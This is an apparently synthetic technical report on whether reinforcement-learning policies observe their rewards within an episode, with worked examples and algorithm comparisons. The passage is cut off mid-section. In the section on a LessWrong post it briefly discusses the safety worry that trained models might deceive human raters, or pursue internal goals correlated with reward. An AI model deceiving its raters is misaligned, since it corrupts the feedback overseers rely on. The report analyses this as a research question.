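# Learning from rewards the agent cannot observe within an episode

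## What the agent sees and what the training algorithm sees

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error. The program acts, the result gets a numerical score called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. A common analogy for newcomers is a dog that learns to sit because sitting earns a biscuit.

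A dog in training gets the biscuit, but in many reinforcement-learning systems the reward goes only to the training algorithm, which uses it to adjust the program's weights (the numbers inside its neural network). The program cannot observe the reward while it is acting. It can lose a point for a forbidden move and, with no trace of the loss in what it observes, make the same move again.

### A small game

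*Reinforcement Learning Problem*, part of an online textbook, describes a suitable game in which an agent moves around a grid of 25 squares. The agent collects prizes that appear in the corners and tries to avoid monsters, which damage it. A repair station undoes the damage. The agent can move up, down, left or right. If it walks into a wall, it stays where it is and loses a point.

The *state* is the complete description of the game at one moment. It consists of the agent's column, its row, whether it is damaged, and which corner holds the prize, if any does. That gives 5 × 5 × 2 × 5 = 250 states. The *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the agent. In this game the agent observes the whole state, but only as a label such as "state 137", and nothing indicates that the number has anything to do with walls. Each *action* produces a *reward*, which is 10 for a prize and −1 for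 a wall. An *episode* is one run of the agent from start to end or time limit, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards.

The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent has observed into a choice of action. The notation $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ stands for the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ picks action $a$ given observation $o$. Walking into the wall is an *illegal action*, one that the rules forbid in the current situation, and the lost point is a *penalty*, a negative reward for an illegal action. This game blocks the illegal move as well as penalizing it, while other environments carry out the move and then apply the penalty.

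Textbooks commonly say that the agent perceives the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, the agent observes both state and reward at every step, and in *Part 1*, the opening chapter of OpenAI's tutorial, it perceives "a reward signal from the environment". This is correct if "agent" includes the learning algorithm as well as the policy, but it is often false of the policy alone, as the code in the same tutorial shows.

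### The policy-gradient update, step by step

The simplest algorithm that trains a policy directly goes by the name REINFORCE, or vanilla policy gradient. OpenAI's *Part 3* implements it in 128 lines, and the path of the reward through them is easy to follow:

1. A function named `get_action` takes the current observation, and nothing else, runs it through the network and draws an action from the resulting probabilities.
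2. The environment responds with a new observation and a reward. The observation goes into the next call of `get_action`. The reward goes into a list.
3. When the episode ends, the code adds up the list and attaches the total to every action of that episode.
4. Once it has a batch of episodes, the code changes the weights in a single step and starts again with the new policy.

The change in the weights follows this estimate:

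$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)\,R(\tau_i), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\hat g$$

Here $N$ is the number of episodes, $R(\tau_i)$ is the return of episode $i$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. (OpenAI writes $s_t$, for state, but explains that in practice the policy gets the observation.) The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the direction to move the weights to make the chosen action more probable. The update multiplies this term by the return, so a negative return moves the weights in the opposite direction. The return is used only in the update, and the policy's only input is $o_t$.

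Suppose an untrained policy gives each of the four actions a probability of 25% in a square with a wall on its right. The agent goes right, hits the wall and loses a point, and the episode ends. The network turns four scores into probabilities with the softmax function, so the gradient is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for the score of "right" and −0.25 for each of the others. Multiplying by the return of −1 and taking a step of size 1 directly on the scores lowers the score of "right" by 0.75 and raises each of the others by 0.25. The probability of "right" in that square drops to about 11%.

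Suppose the episode had continued. The agent would be in the same square, with the same observation and weights, so the probability of hitting the wall again would still be 25%, despite the penalty.

Weighting every action by the whole return credits it with earlier rewards that it could not have affected. The standard refinement weights each action only by the rewards from that moment on. If the agent hits the wall three times in a row and nothing else happens, the three actions get weights of −3, −2 and −1. OpenAI's *Proof for Don’t Let the Past Distract You* shows that this leaves the expected update unchanged. An earlier reward is a constant with respect to a later action, and the expected value of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ times a constant is zero because the probabilities must always sum to one. So the first penalty is absent from the policy's input at the second move, and on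 average it contributes nothing to the update for that move either.

Practical versions also subtract a baseline, such as the average return, so that below-average behaviour becomes less likely even when its return is positive. Stanford's lecture *Policy Gradients* (2026) summarises the method as doing more of the good stuff and less of the bad stuff. In its example, a simulated humanoid earns reward for forward velocity. It falls forwards in one of a handful of attempts and falls backwards, stands still or shuffles about in the others, so the update encourages falling forwards.

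Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, keeps this structure. It replaces the return with an estimated *advantage* $\hat A_t$: how much better an action turned out than the policy's average from the same state. A value function, or critic, which is usually another neural network, learns to predict that average from past rewards. PPO then maximises

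$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(r_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

where $r_t(\theta)$, despite the letter, is no reward: it is the new probability of the action divided by the old one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action with a negative advantage stops pushing on the weights once its probability has fallen to 80% of the old value. A 25% chance of walking into the wall comes down to roughly 20%, and the policy goes off to collect new data. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the same formula, learned value function included, as background to the training of language models.

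PPO can update the policy partway through an episode, because it runs the policy for a fixed number of steps before each update, and that number may be far smaller than the number of steps in an episode. In a long training episode the weights can change several times, so an agent may avoid the wall late in the episode because of a penalty early in it. The penalty still affects behaviour through the weights, so this can no longer happen once training is over and the weights are fixed.

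In *training-time reinforcement*, the training algorithm uses reward to change the policy's weights. *In-episode observability* means that the policy receives the reward or penalty as an input while the episode is running. REINFORCE and PPO rely on training-time reinforcement and, in their usual set-up, provide no in-episode observability.

### Other designs

Q-learning estimates the return $Q(s,a)$ that follows each action and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. It belongs to the temporal-difference methods, which do not wait for an episode to finish. As DI-engine's *Basic Concepts*, from the documentation of a software library, explains, their one-step target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. For Q-learning the update is

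$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

with $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Start every estimate at zero with $\alpha = 0.5$. One collision brings the estimate for "right" to −0.5, the other three are still at zero, and an agent that takes the best estimate tries one of them on the very next move. The penalty has corrected the agent within the episode without ever being an input to its choice, because the learning algorithm runs between one move and the next. Switch the learning off and the correction stops.

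*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduces MuZero, a program that learns a model of its environment and uses it to search through possible futures before each move. The search uses the rewards that the model predicts at each imagined step. MuZero stores the real rewards with its past episodes and later uses them as training targets. The search starts only from past observations, so penalties the model has learned to predict can affect it, but a penalty the agent has just incurred cannot.

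Decision Transformers do put the reward into the input. In *Decision Transformer* (2021), Chen, Lu and colleagues trained a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, on stored episodes. It predicts each action from earlier states, earlier actions and the *returns-to-go*, the sums of reward still to come. To run it, the user sets a desired total, and the program subtracts the reward received after each action. If the user asks for 10 and the agent hits the wall, the next input is 10 − (−1) = 11. The input therefore contains the penalty, as the change from 10 to 11, while both numbers remain in the network's context, which spanned 30 steps in three of the four Atari games and 50 in Pong. Whether the network uses the penalty depends on what it learned from the stored episodes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still presents the design in this form.

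AIXI is a theoretical ideal that no computer can run. In Marcus Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), it receives a real-valued reward along with each observation. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) writes the pair as a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$ and makes the next action depend on the entire history of actions and percepts. AIXI considers every computable environment $\nu$ and gives each an initial weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that generates it. It updates these weights as percepts come in and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. It has no separate training phase. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out, the reward function is also unknown to AIXI at the start. A penalty is therefore evidence about which environment AIXI is in. After one penalized collision with a wall, environments in which hitting a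 wall carries no penalty lose their weight.

Designers can also add the last reward to the observation of a *recurrent policy*, one with a memory of earlier steps in the same episode.

| Design | Where the reward goes | Is the actual reward an input to the next choice of action? |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | To the update, after a batch of episodes | No |
| PPO | To the update of policy and critic, after a fixed number of steps | No |
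| Q-learning that updates during the episode | To the update, between one action and the next | No, though the new estimates affect the next choice |
| Planning with a learned reward model | To the training of the model; the search uses predicted rewards | No |
| Decision Transformer | To the training data, and to the running target during the episode | Yes, by subtraction from the target |
| AIXI | To the history from which it chooses | Yes |
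| Recurrent agent fed its last reward | To the update and to the policy's next input | Yes |

### Do models "get" reward?

Sam Ringer's *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues from this setup that reward should be described as a means of selection, not an incentive. Ringer asks the reader to look at training from the model's side, pretending that the model is conscious. It wakes up in an environment with no memories, takes a number of actions, falls unconscious, and wakes up again with no memories and a slightly altered mind. It never receives a reward. On this account, a more accurate version of the dog story has a trainer who gives out no biscuits, but asks 100 dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills those that don't.

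The post applies this to a common worry in AI safety, that models will deceive human raters to get more reward. Ringer divides this into two worries. The first is that raters who lack information may reward bad behaviour, which training will then reinforce whether or not the model is pursuing a goal. The second is that training may produce a model with an internal goal that correlates with reward, and that deception may serve that goal.

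One reader replied that the account fits the most basic policy-gradient methods, while others add a critic that learns directly from the reward. Ringer answered that the critic is used only in the update, so nothing changes for the policy network. A second reader objected that the critic and policy often share weights, so for practical purposes the policy gets all the information it needs about the reward. Schulman and colleagues do allow for shared weights, although they kept the two networks separate when they compared versions of PPO on simulated robots. But the second reader overlooked that, although shared weights can store what the reward function generally rewards, they cannot hold a penalty from the current episode unless an update has happened since.

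Ringer supposed that MuZero's search favours plans that score well on a learned value function, and a reader could not recall whether predicted rewards also count. Schrittwieser and colleagues do use reward estimates, along with policy and value estimates, at every node of the search, but all three are still predictions. Ringer agreed that Decision Transformers get reward, since it is an explicit input, but classed them as generative models, not as systems that want reward.

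Two readers questioned the comparison with animals. One noted that a dog's biscuit goes to its stomach, while its brain receives a signal that something tasty has arrived. That signal sets off chemical changes that rearrange the brain, which looks rather like a gradient update. Breeding is a worse analogy, since gradient descent works on a single network and uses the measured relation between its weights and its behaviour, which a breeder does not need to know. The other reader asked how a model in training differs from a human brain, which experience also rewrites from one millisecond to the next. The reply was that a brain remembers its earlier inputs, thoughts and actions. That seems right, and it is the difference that matters for repeated mistakes. A dog can learn from a biscuit both by rewiring and by remembering, whereas the policy at the wall can learn only by rewiring, which happens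 late.

Ringer's post overreaches in treating it as obvious that a model that never sees the reward will learn some other goal. Readers objected that a capable enough model could form an internal representation of whatever the reward function measures and pursue that. Suppose the reward is the number of letter e's in a text. Ringer would call the resulting model a maximiser of e's rather than of reward, but agreed that this difference disappears if one treats a reward function as a ranking of outcomes. The absence of reward from the input limits what a policy can react to during an episode, but it doesn't settle what goals training produces.

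The post's main example has the same weakness. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in the game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was moved, the agent kept going right. Ringer finds this less puzzling once reward is seen as a means of selection. One reader gave the example of a dog that gets biscuits for answering sums, where the answer is always 6, and that learns to put its paw on the 6. The dog does receive the biscuits. In both cases training failed to separate two behaviours, and it made no difference who received the reward.

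### Two meanings of "RL agent"

Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "RL agent". Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory and AI safety, pointed out that it can mean a policy trained by a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as REINFORCE, or an agent that, like AIXI, takes reward as an input and maximises its expected total. Dai proposed calling the first an "RL-trained agent" and the second a "reward-maximizer". The other person in the exchange thought only the first meaning was sound. Dai replied that the phrase originally meant an agent designed to solve a reinforcement-learning problem, and that many writers still call AIXI a reinforcement learning agent. Dai also guessed that an RL-trained agent is less likely to become a reward-maximizer if it has no direct access to its step rewards, which bears on whether designers should show an agent its reward.

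Whether an agent can observe its reward within an episode is separate from both properties. A Decision Transformer receives its reward but acts to reach whatever total the user specifies, even a low one. A recurrent policy that receives its previous reward as input may use it only to infer the rules of the task.

### Visible, inferable and hidden rules

A policy that never receives the penalty may still have other ways of telling which actions are illegal.

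Under a *visible rule*, the current observation determines which actions are illegal. Farama Foundation's *Taxi*, the documentation of a standard practice environment, describes one. A taxi on a five-by-five grid fetches a passenger from one of four marked squares and drives to another. Delivery earns 20 points, an ordinary step costs 1, and an illegal pick-up or drop-off costs 10. The observation is a single number:

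((row × 5 + column) × 5 + passenger location) × 4 + destination

When the taxi is on the red square in the top left corner and a passenger is waiting there for a ride to green, the agent observes the number 1, and a pick-up is legal. If the passenger is waiting at yellow instead, the agent observes 9, and a pick-up loses it 10 points. The rule is visible to the agent because 9 always stands for the same situation, so the agent can learn not to attempt a pick-up there even though the number itself doesn't state the rule. The walls of the monster game are visible in the same sense, since they never move and the state label fixes the agent's position. Separately from the observation, *Taxi* also supplies a list of the actions that would change the state. The Farama Foundation's *Action Masking in the Taxi Environment* shows how to use this list to rule out the other actions in advance.

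An *inferable rule* is one that can be inferred from the history of the agent's observations and actions, but not from the current observation alone. Suppose the walls in the monster game move at the start of every episode, the agent observes only its position, and every legal move succeeds. The agent's position then no longer determines which moves are legal. But if the agent tries to move right and stays in the same square, there is a wall on the right, and a policy with a record of the attempt has enough information to infer this.

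A *hidden rule* varies between episodes, and the agent could discover it only if it were shown the penalty. For example, in a version of the grid without walls, the game could choose one square at random in each episode to be forbidden. The agent could enter that square like any other, but the game would take off a point. If the agent makes the same moves in two episodes with different forbidden squares, it gets the same observations. Only the rewards differ, and in REINFORCE those go to the training algorithm.

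## Theory: why even an optimal policy can repeat an illegal action

### Visible rules

Suppose the environment refuses an illegal action and the observation stays the same. A *memoryless* policy, which acts on the current observation alone, then has the same input as before and the same chance of making the same mistake. If that chance is $p$, the policy makes exactly $k$ illegal attempts before its first legal action with probability $p^k(1-p)$, so the expected number of illegal attempts is

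$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} k\,p^k(1-p) = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The untrained policy has $p = 0.25$ at the wall, so this comes to a third of a collision per visit on average. At $p = 0.9$ the average is nine, and at $p = 1$ the agent keeps walking into the wall until the time limit.

Training can fix this by lowering $p$. Let $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds of the illegal action, so that the expected number of illegal attempts is $e^z$. If each attempt loses one point, the slope of the expected return with respect to $z$ is $-e^z$, which is steepest when the policy makes the most illegal attempts. Starting from nine expected attempts, exact gradient steps of size 0.1 bring the number down to 3.7, then 2.5, and below one after eight updates. Getting to 0.1 takes just under a hundred updates, and a softmax policy never reaches zero.

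This fails when $p$ is very close to 1 and the episode has a time limit. The policy then fills nearly every episode with the illegal action and gets the same return each time, so the training algorithm has no differences in return to learn from. Exploration, meaning occasional random actions, has to produce the first episodes with a higher return.

Given enough exploration, an agent can in principle learn an optimal policy without observing the penalty. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, restate the classical result that when a policy observes the full state, some deterministic memoryless policy does at least as well as any policy that uses the history. So in a fully observed game with a visible rule, neither memory nor a view of the penalty can raise the best achievable return. The best policy may still repeat an illegal action if the environment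 carries it out and the gain exceeds the penalty, as when an action gains 3 points and incurs a penalty of 2. The remedy in that case is a larger penalty, since the policy already has the information it needs.

### Visible rules that the policy has not learned to read

The observation may determine which actions are illegal even though the policy has had too few examples to learn the connection. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated this with a guessing game. Each episode presents one image from FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten categories, and the agent guesses the category. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong guess costs a point, and the same image comes up again, up to a limit of 20 steps. (A wrong guess isn't illegal in the ordinary sense, but the structure is the same: a penalty, an unchanged observation and another try.)

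They trained a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to produce Q-learning's estimates, on 10,000 images. Before training, they filled its store of experience with every possible guess for every training image, so poor exploration is unlikely to explain the results. On new images, the trained policy either guessed right at once or made the same wrong guess at every step. Two variants did better. One guessed at random after a first failure, and the other tried the categories from most to least likely without repeating any. All three performed equally well on the training images.

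That last detail explains why more training on the same images does not help. A policy that gives the right answer at the first step never reaches a second step, so nothing in its training distinguishes good from bad behaviour after a mistake. More images would make wrong first guesses rarer, but the policy would still repeat the wrong guesses it did make.

Further training sometimes does harm. Ghosh and colleagues also trained agents with PPO on 50 levels of a maze game. The agents' return on new levels fell during training and ended below that of their initial random policy.

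### Inferable rules and the use of memory

In the guessing game, the episode continues only after a wrong guess, so an agent that remembers its guesses can rule them out without seeing the penalty. This makes the correct answer to an unfamiliar image inferable, in this report's terms, but the deep Q-network's policy had no way to use the fact that the episode had continued.

To see how much memory helps, suppose the training images let us infer, at best, that an image is a shirt with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2.

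| Policy | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always "shirt" | 4 |
| Random, with equal probabilities | 1 |
| Random, 80% "shirt" and 20% "coat" | 1 |
| Random, two thirds "shirt" and one third "coat" | 0.8 |
| "Shirt" first, then "coat" | 0.2 |

Always guessing "shirt" is wrong 20 times in a fifth of the episodes. Only the policy in the last row needs memory. Ghosh and colleagues derive that the best memoryless policy guesses each label with probability proportional to the square root of that label's probability, here 2 to 1. If a policy guesses label $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, it makes $(1-\pi(y))/\pi(y)$ wrong guesses on average when $y$ is correct, by the same formula as at the wall. Minimising the average number of wrong guesses over the labels makes $p(y)/\pi(y)^2$ equal for all of them, so $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p(y)}$.

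The right amount of randomness depends on how unsure the policy should be, so adding it indiscriminately isn't a substitute. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, an agent should move decisively in mazes like those it trained on and explore at random in unfamiliar ones. They prove that standard techniques which reward randomness everywhere can do arbitrarily badly.

The standard model of such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent's observation may not reveal the full state. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) studied what a memoryless policy can achieve in a POMDP in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. Their main example has two states that look identical to the agent and two actions, A and B. In each state, one action gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while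 the other action gives $-R$ and leaves the agent where it is. A is the rewarded action in one state, and B is in the other.

With $R = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that observes the state earns 1 at every step, for a return of 10. A deterministic memoryless policy must always choose the same action, so at best it earns one reward and then repeats the wrong action forever, for a return of 1 − 9 = −8. Choosing by coin toss at each step gives an expected return of 0. Singh and colleagues point out that these gaps grow without limit as $R$ increases. Confusing just two states can therefore lower the return by an arbitrarily large amount. Randomising can recover an arbitrarily large amount of that loss and still leave the agent arbitrarily far below the return it could get by observing the state.

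Alternating between A and B nearly solves the problem. After playing A, the agent is always in the state where B is right, because a correct A moves it there and a wrong A leaves it there. At worst, the alternating agent gets only the first step wrong and earns a return of −1 + 9 = 8. It only has to remember its last action. Seeing the reward wouldn't help, because it should switch whether the last reward was good or bad.

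Kaelbling (1996) describes a robot version, in which an agent looks for a printer in a building where some places look alike. Any deterministic policy without memory takes infinitely many steps on average. *State-Free Stochastic Policies*, a page of the same survey, explains that an agent that acts with some randomness does not stay stuck in the hall forever.

In the monster game with walls that move between episodes, remembering only observations may not be enough to keep the agent from repeating an illegal move. Being in the same square twice in a row shows that some move failed, but not which one. An agent with a deterministic policy could in principle work out its past actions from its remembered observations, but one that draws its actions at random can't, so the designer has to feed the last action back as an input. With that record, the agent needs only one collision per wall, but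 without it the expected number is $p/(1-p)$ on every visit.

A recurrent policy also has to learn what to remember. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) describes an agent that goes back and forth along a corridor of five cells, earning a reward for loading at one end and for unloading at the other. The agent can observe whether it is at one end, at the other, or in between, but not whether it is carrying a load. It can infer this from which end it visited last. But the load makes no difference to any future observation, so a compact memory designed only to predict observations will leave it out, and will lose information about reward as a result. Such a memory needs five numbers, while the full description has ten states. Reinforcement during training can teach a recurrent policy to keep the relevant part of its history, even though the policy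 never receives the reward as an input.

### How hard it is to find the best memoryless policy

When a memoryless agent keeps repeating an action, it is hard to tell whether it is following the best memoryless policy or training failed to find that policy. Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast general method. Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, avoid this difficulty by improving the policy one time step at a time. Their method never makes the policy worse, but it may stop at a *local* optimum, which no change at a single step can improve.

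The computation is also hard for policies with a small memory. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether such policies can reach a goal with probability as close to 1 as desired. This makes it one of the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

These are worst-case results, and ordinary problems are often easier. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that memoryless policies perform fairly well in many partially observable settings. On a large benchmark that van Zuijlen and Antunes cite, memoryless policies came within 20% of the optimal value in 60% of the problems. Because of these results, they doubt that randomised policies are generally better than deterministic ones, and they prefer deterministic policies where predictability and safety matter. Their own policies may choose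 differently at different time steps, so in the two-state example they could alternate between A and B by using the time step instead of memory.

### Hidden rules: a worked example

When a rule is hidden, the agent sees no clue about it that it could remember. Suppose a game has ten steps and two actions, A and B. At the start of each episode, the game makes either A (with probability 0.3) or B (with probability 0.7) illegal for the whole episode. It carries out both actions in the same way, and the observation never depends on which one is illegal. Each step gives a reward of 1 and an illegal action subtracts 2, so a legal step is worth 1 and an illegal step −1.

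If the policy observes the penalty, it can play A first and switch to B if penalized. In 70% of episodes it earns 10. In the other 30% it loses 1 and then earns 9, for a total of 8. The expected return is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, with an average of 0.3 illegal actions per episode.

If the policy does not receive the penalty, its inputs are the same in both kinds of episode. Let $q_t$ be the probability that it plays A at step $t$. This probability cannot depend on which action is illegal, so the expected return is

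$$\sum_{t=1}^{10}\left[q_t(0.7-0.3) + (1-q_t)(0.3-0.7)\right] = \sum_{t=1}^{10}(0.8\,q_t - 0.4)$$

Every term is largest at $q_t = 1$, so the best policy always plays A, for a return of 4. It takes no illegal actions in 70% of episodes and ten in the other 30%, an average of three per episode.

Training can't close the gap between 4 and 9.4. The calculation holds however the policy arrives at $q_t$, so it applies to a network of any size, with or without memory of its observations and actions. Unlike in the two-state example, randomising doesn't help here, because moving any probability from A to B lowers the return.

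An untrained policy that picks at random takes five illegal actions per episode on average, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking one at all ten steps. Training cuts the average to three, but it also makes the agent play A at all ten steps whenever A is illegal. Someone who watched only one of those episodes might conclude that the agent had learned nothing.

The policy must receive both the penalty and the action that incurred it. For example, a policy that receives its last reward but not its last action can play B after a penalty and A otherwise. If A is illegal, this policy returns to A after every successful B, so it incurs a penalty at every other step.

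| What the policy receives | What it does | Expected return | Illegal actions on average | Illegal actions when A is illegal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Always plays A | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Last reward only | Plays B after a penalty, otherwise A | 7 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Last reward and last action | Starts with A, switches after a penalty | 9.4 | 0.3 | 1 |
| The rule itself | Plays the legal action | 10 | 0 | 0 |

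For an episode of $N$ steps, a penalty of $c$ and a probability $\varepsilon$ (below one half) that A is illegal, the expected return is $N - c\varepsilon N$ if the agent does not receive the penalty as an input and $N - c\varepsilon$ if it does. The difference, $c\varepsilon(N-1)$, grows with episode length. It is zero when $N = 1$ because an agent that acts only once cannot use what it learns from the penalty.

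If A and B are the only options, raising the penalty increases the loss without changing the behaviour. With a third action, waiting, which is always legal and earns 0, an agent that doesn't see the penalty should wait throughout once $c$ exceeds about 3.3, because A then earns less than 0 on average. An agent that sees the penalty should still try A until $c$ exceeds about 33, because it can learn from one mistake how to earn 1 at each of the other nine steps. So a heavy penalty on a hidden rule can eliminate illegal actions, but it does so by making the agent wait at every step.

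Ghosh and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 and a second gives −2 in half of the possible environments, and the rewards are swapped in the other half. The best memoryless policy takes neither action and stays put, which is not optimal in any of the environments. They also show that always taking an action can be worse than acting at random, even when the action is right with probability arbitrarily close to 1, as long as the penalty for the rare failures is large enough. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 per step in 99% of episodes and −199 per step in the other 1%. Always taking it gives an average reward of about −1 per step, and taking it half the time gives about −0.5.

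### Reward as evidence

In a POMDP an ideal agent keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each state the environment might be in. After an action $a$ and an observation $z$, it updates the belief $b$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') \propto \sum_s b(s)\,T(s,a,s')\,O(a,s',z)$$

$T$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $O$ is the probability of the observation. The reward does not appear. Izadi and Precup (2005), in *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argue that it should, because it can help to identify the hidden state. The updated rule has one more factor, as Izadi (2007), in *On Knowledge Representation and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, sets it out:

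$$b'(s') \propto \sum_s b(s)\,T(s,a,s')\,O(a,s',z)\,P(r \mid s,a,s')$$

In the ten-step game, the state is which action is illegal. Under the standard rule, the belief that A is illegal stays at 0.3 even after ten illegal actions, because the observation is equally likely either way. Under the extended rule, taking A once moves the belief to 1 if a penalty follows and to 0 if none does. Unreliable penalties are also informative. If only 80% of illegal actions were penalized, taking A once without a penalty would lower the belief from 0.3 to 0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7), or about 0.08.

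An agent that sees the reward can always ignore it, so with ideal planning the extra input never lowers the best achievable return. It raises that return only if it adds useful information to the history. At some point the agent actually reaches, different rewards must lead to different beliefs, and no single way of continuing can be best under all of them. In the two-state example of Singh and colleagues, the reward adds nothing useful because the agent's last action already determines the state. If the ten-step game drew a new illegal action at every step, seeing the penalty would give the agent new information, but none about the next step. The best policy would play A throughout and return 4 whether or not the agent saw the penalty.

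Izadi tested the extended update on five standard problems, giving the planner a complete model of each. The returns below come from an approximate planning method and are averaged over repeated runs.

| Problem | Return with the standard belief | Return with reward in the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 240.63 | 352.9 |
| Coffee | −1.92 | −0.97 |
| Shuttle | 32.95 | 32.96 |
| 4×4 grid | 3.73 | 3.75 |
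| Line with two goals | 1.24 | 0.48 |

The results mostly agree with the general condition. In the network and coffee problems, the rewards give more information about the state than the observations do, and the return improves. In the grid problem, the rewards and observations give the same information, and in the shuttle problem the rewards add information only for certain actions, so the return hardly changes in either problem.

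In the line problem, adding the reward made the agent much less uncertain about its state, yet its return dropped. The extra information can't itself have caused the drop, since the agent was free to ignore it, so the approximate planner or the choice of runs is the likelier cause. An exact method gave 0.466 in both versions, so what the agent learned from the reward didn't affect the value of its decisions.

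The extra information also increased computing time on some problems. The exact method took about a quarter longer on the network problem with rewards included. But on the coffee problem, the planner finished quickly with rewards and failed to finish within five hours without them.

Baisero and Amato object to treating rewards as observations. They argue that rewards serve to rank behaviours and are not a feature of the environment, and that an agent that can infer the state from its rewards is solving a different problem from the one the POMDP poses. They also note that rewards are often available during training but not during execution. This is a good reason not to assume that a deployed agent will observe its rewards, but it doesn't contradict Izadi and Precup. The agent whose return rises from 4 to 9.4 is solving a different and easier problem, and a designer who can deliver the penalty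 at run time may well prefer that problem.

### Weight updates during the episode

A possible objection is that the policy may not need to see the penalty, since Q-learning that updates after every step can correct the policy within the episode. How well this works depends on the learning rate $\alpha$. *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning* (Barfuss and Mann, 2021) describes $\alpha$ as regulating how much new information enters each update.

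In the ten-step game, the long-run average reward is 0.4 for A and −0.4 for B. Suppose a Q-learner starts an episode with these averages as its estimates and always picks the higher one. (Neither action affects what happens later, so later rewards can be left out.) In an episode where A is illegal, each penalty moves the estimate for A a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards −1. After $n$ penalties the estimate is

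$$Q_n(A) = -1 + 1.4\,(1-\alpha)^n$$

and the agent switches to B once this falls below −0.4. With $\alpha = 0.5$ that takes two penalties. With $\alpha = 0.1$ it takes nine, so the agent finds the legal action just in time for the last step. With $\alpha = 0.01$ it takes 85, and the episode is long over.

A learning rate above about 0.57 makes the agent switch after one penalty, which nearly removes the failure in this toy problem. However, the new estimates carry over into the next episode, for which the illegal action is redrawn. An agent that always switches after a penalty and otherwise repeats its last action will start each episode with the action that was legal in the previous one. That first action is illegal with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, compared with 0.3 for an agent that starts every episode with A. The switching agent's expected return is 9.16, slightly below 9.4.

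Updates this large are impractical for neural networks. The same weights are used in many situations, so a step big enough to reverse a choice after one penalty would also disturb unrelated behaviour. A further problem is that policy-gradient training usually averages each update over many episodes. In the ten-step game, about 70% of those episodes reward A, so an update in the middle of an episode makes A more probable on average, even for agents that are being penalised for it at that moment.

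All of this presupposes that learning is still going on. Developers commonly freeze the weights before deployment, and Ghosh and colleagues build this into their definition of the problem: they judge a policy by its return in a single test episode, with no further training. Keeping the learning switched on would help only if something in the deployed environment also computed the reward. (In some settings the reward is missing even during training.)

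A recurrent policy that receives its last action and last reward can switch from A to B with frozen weights, because the switch happens in its memory. The switch is lost when the episode ends. Without those inputs, an agent with frozen weights that always plays A will play it ten times in every episode where A is illegal.

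## Theory and small experiments: when the training algorithm also lacks the reward

In every example so far, the training algorithm received the reward even when the policy did not. But suppose a household robot spills water while its owner is out. Nobody records a penalty, so neither the policy nor the training algorithm receives one.

A policy that can't observe its reward can still learn a rule based on what it does observe, as long as the training algorithm receives the reward. Otherwise, the agent may fail to learn even that rule. For example, the robot's camera may show the puddle, but without the reward, no update makes spilling less likely.

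If rewards are available during training and stop only after deployment, the problem is the milder one. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) discusses agents that balance several objectives and take the rewards collected so far as an input. If those rewards stop after deployment, a designer can use the original policy to train a second one that works without them, or substitute a model that predicts them. Substituting predictions after training is not always safe, because the best policy with predicted rewards may differ from the best policy with real ones.

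### Monitored Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a fully observed task, made up of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, add a second process, the monitor, which controls whether the agent observes its reward. The combination, a Mon-MDP, has these parts beyond the ordinary states and actions:

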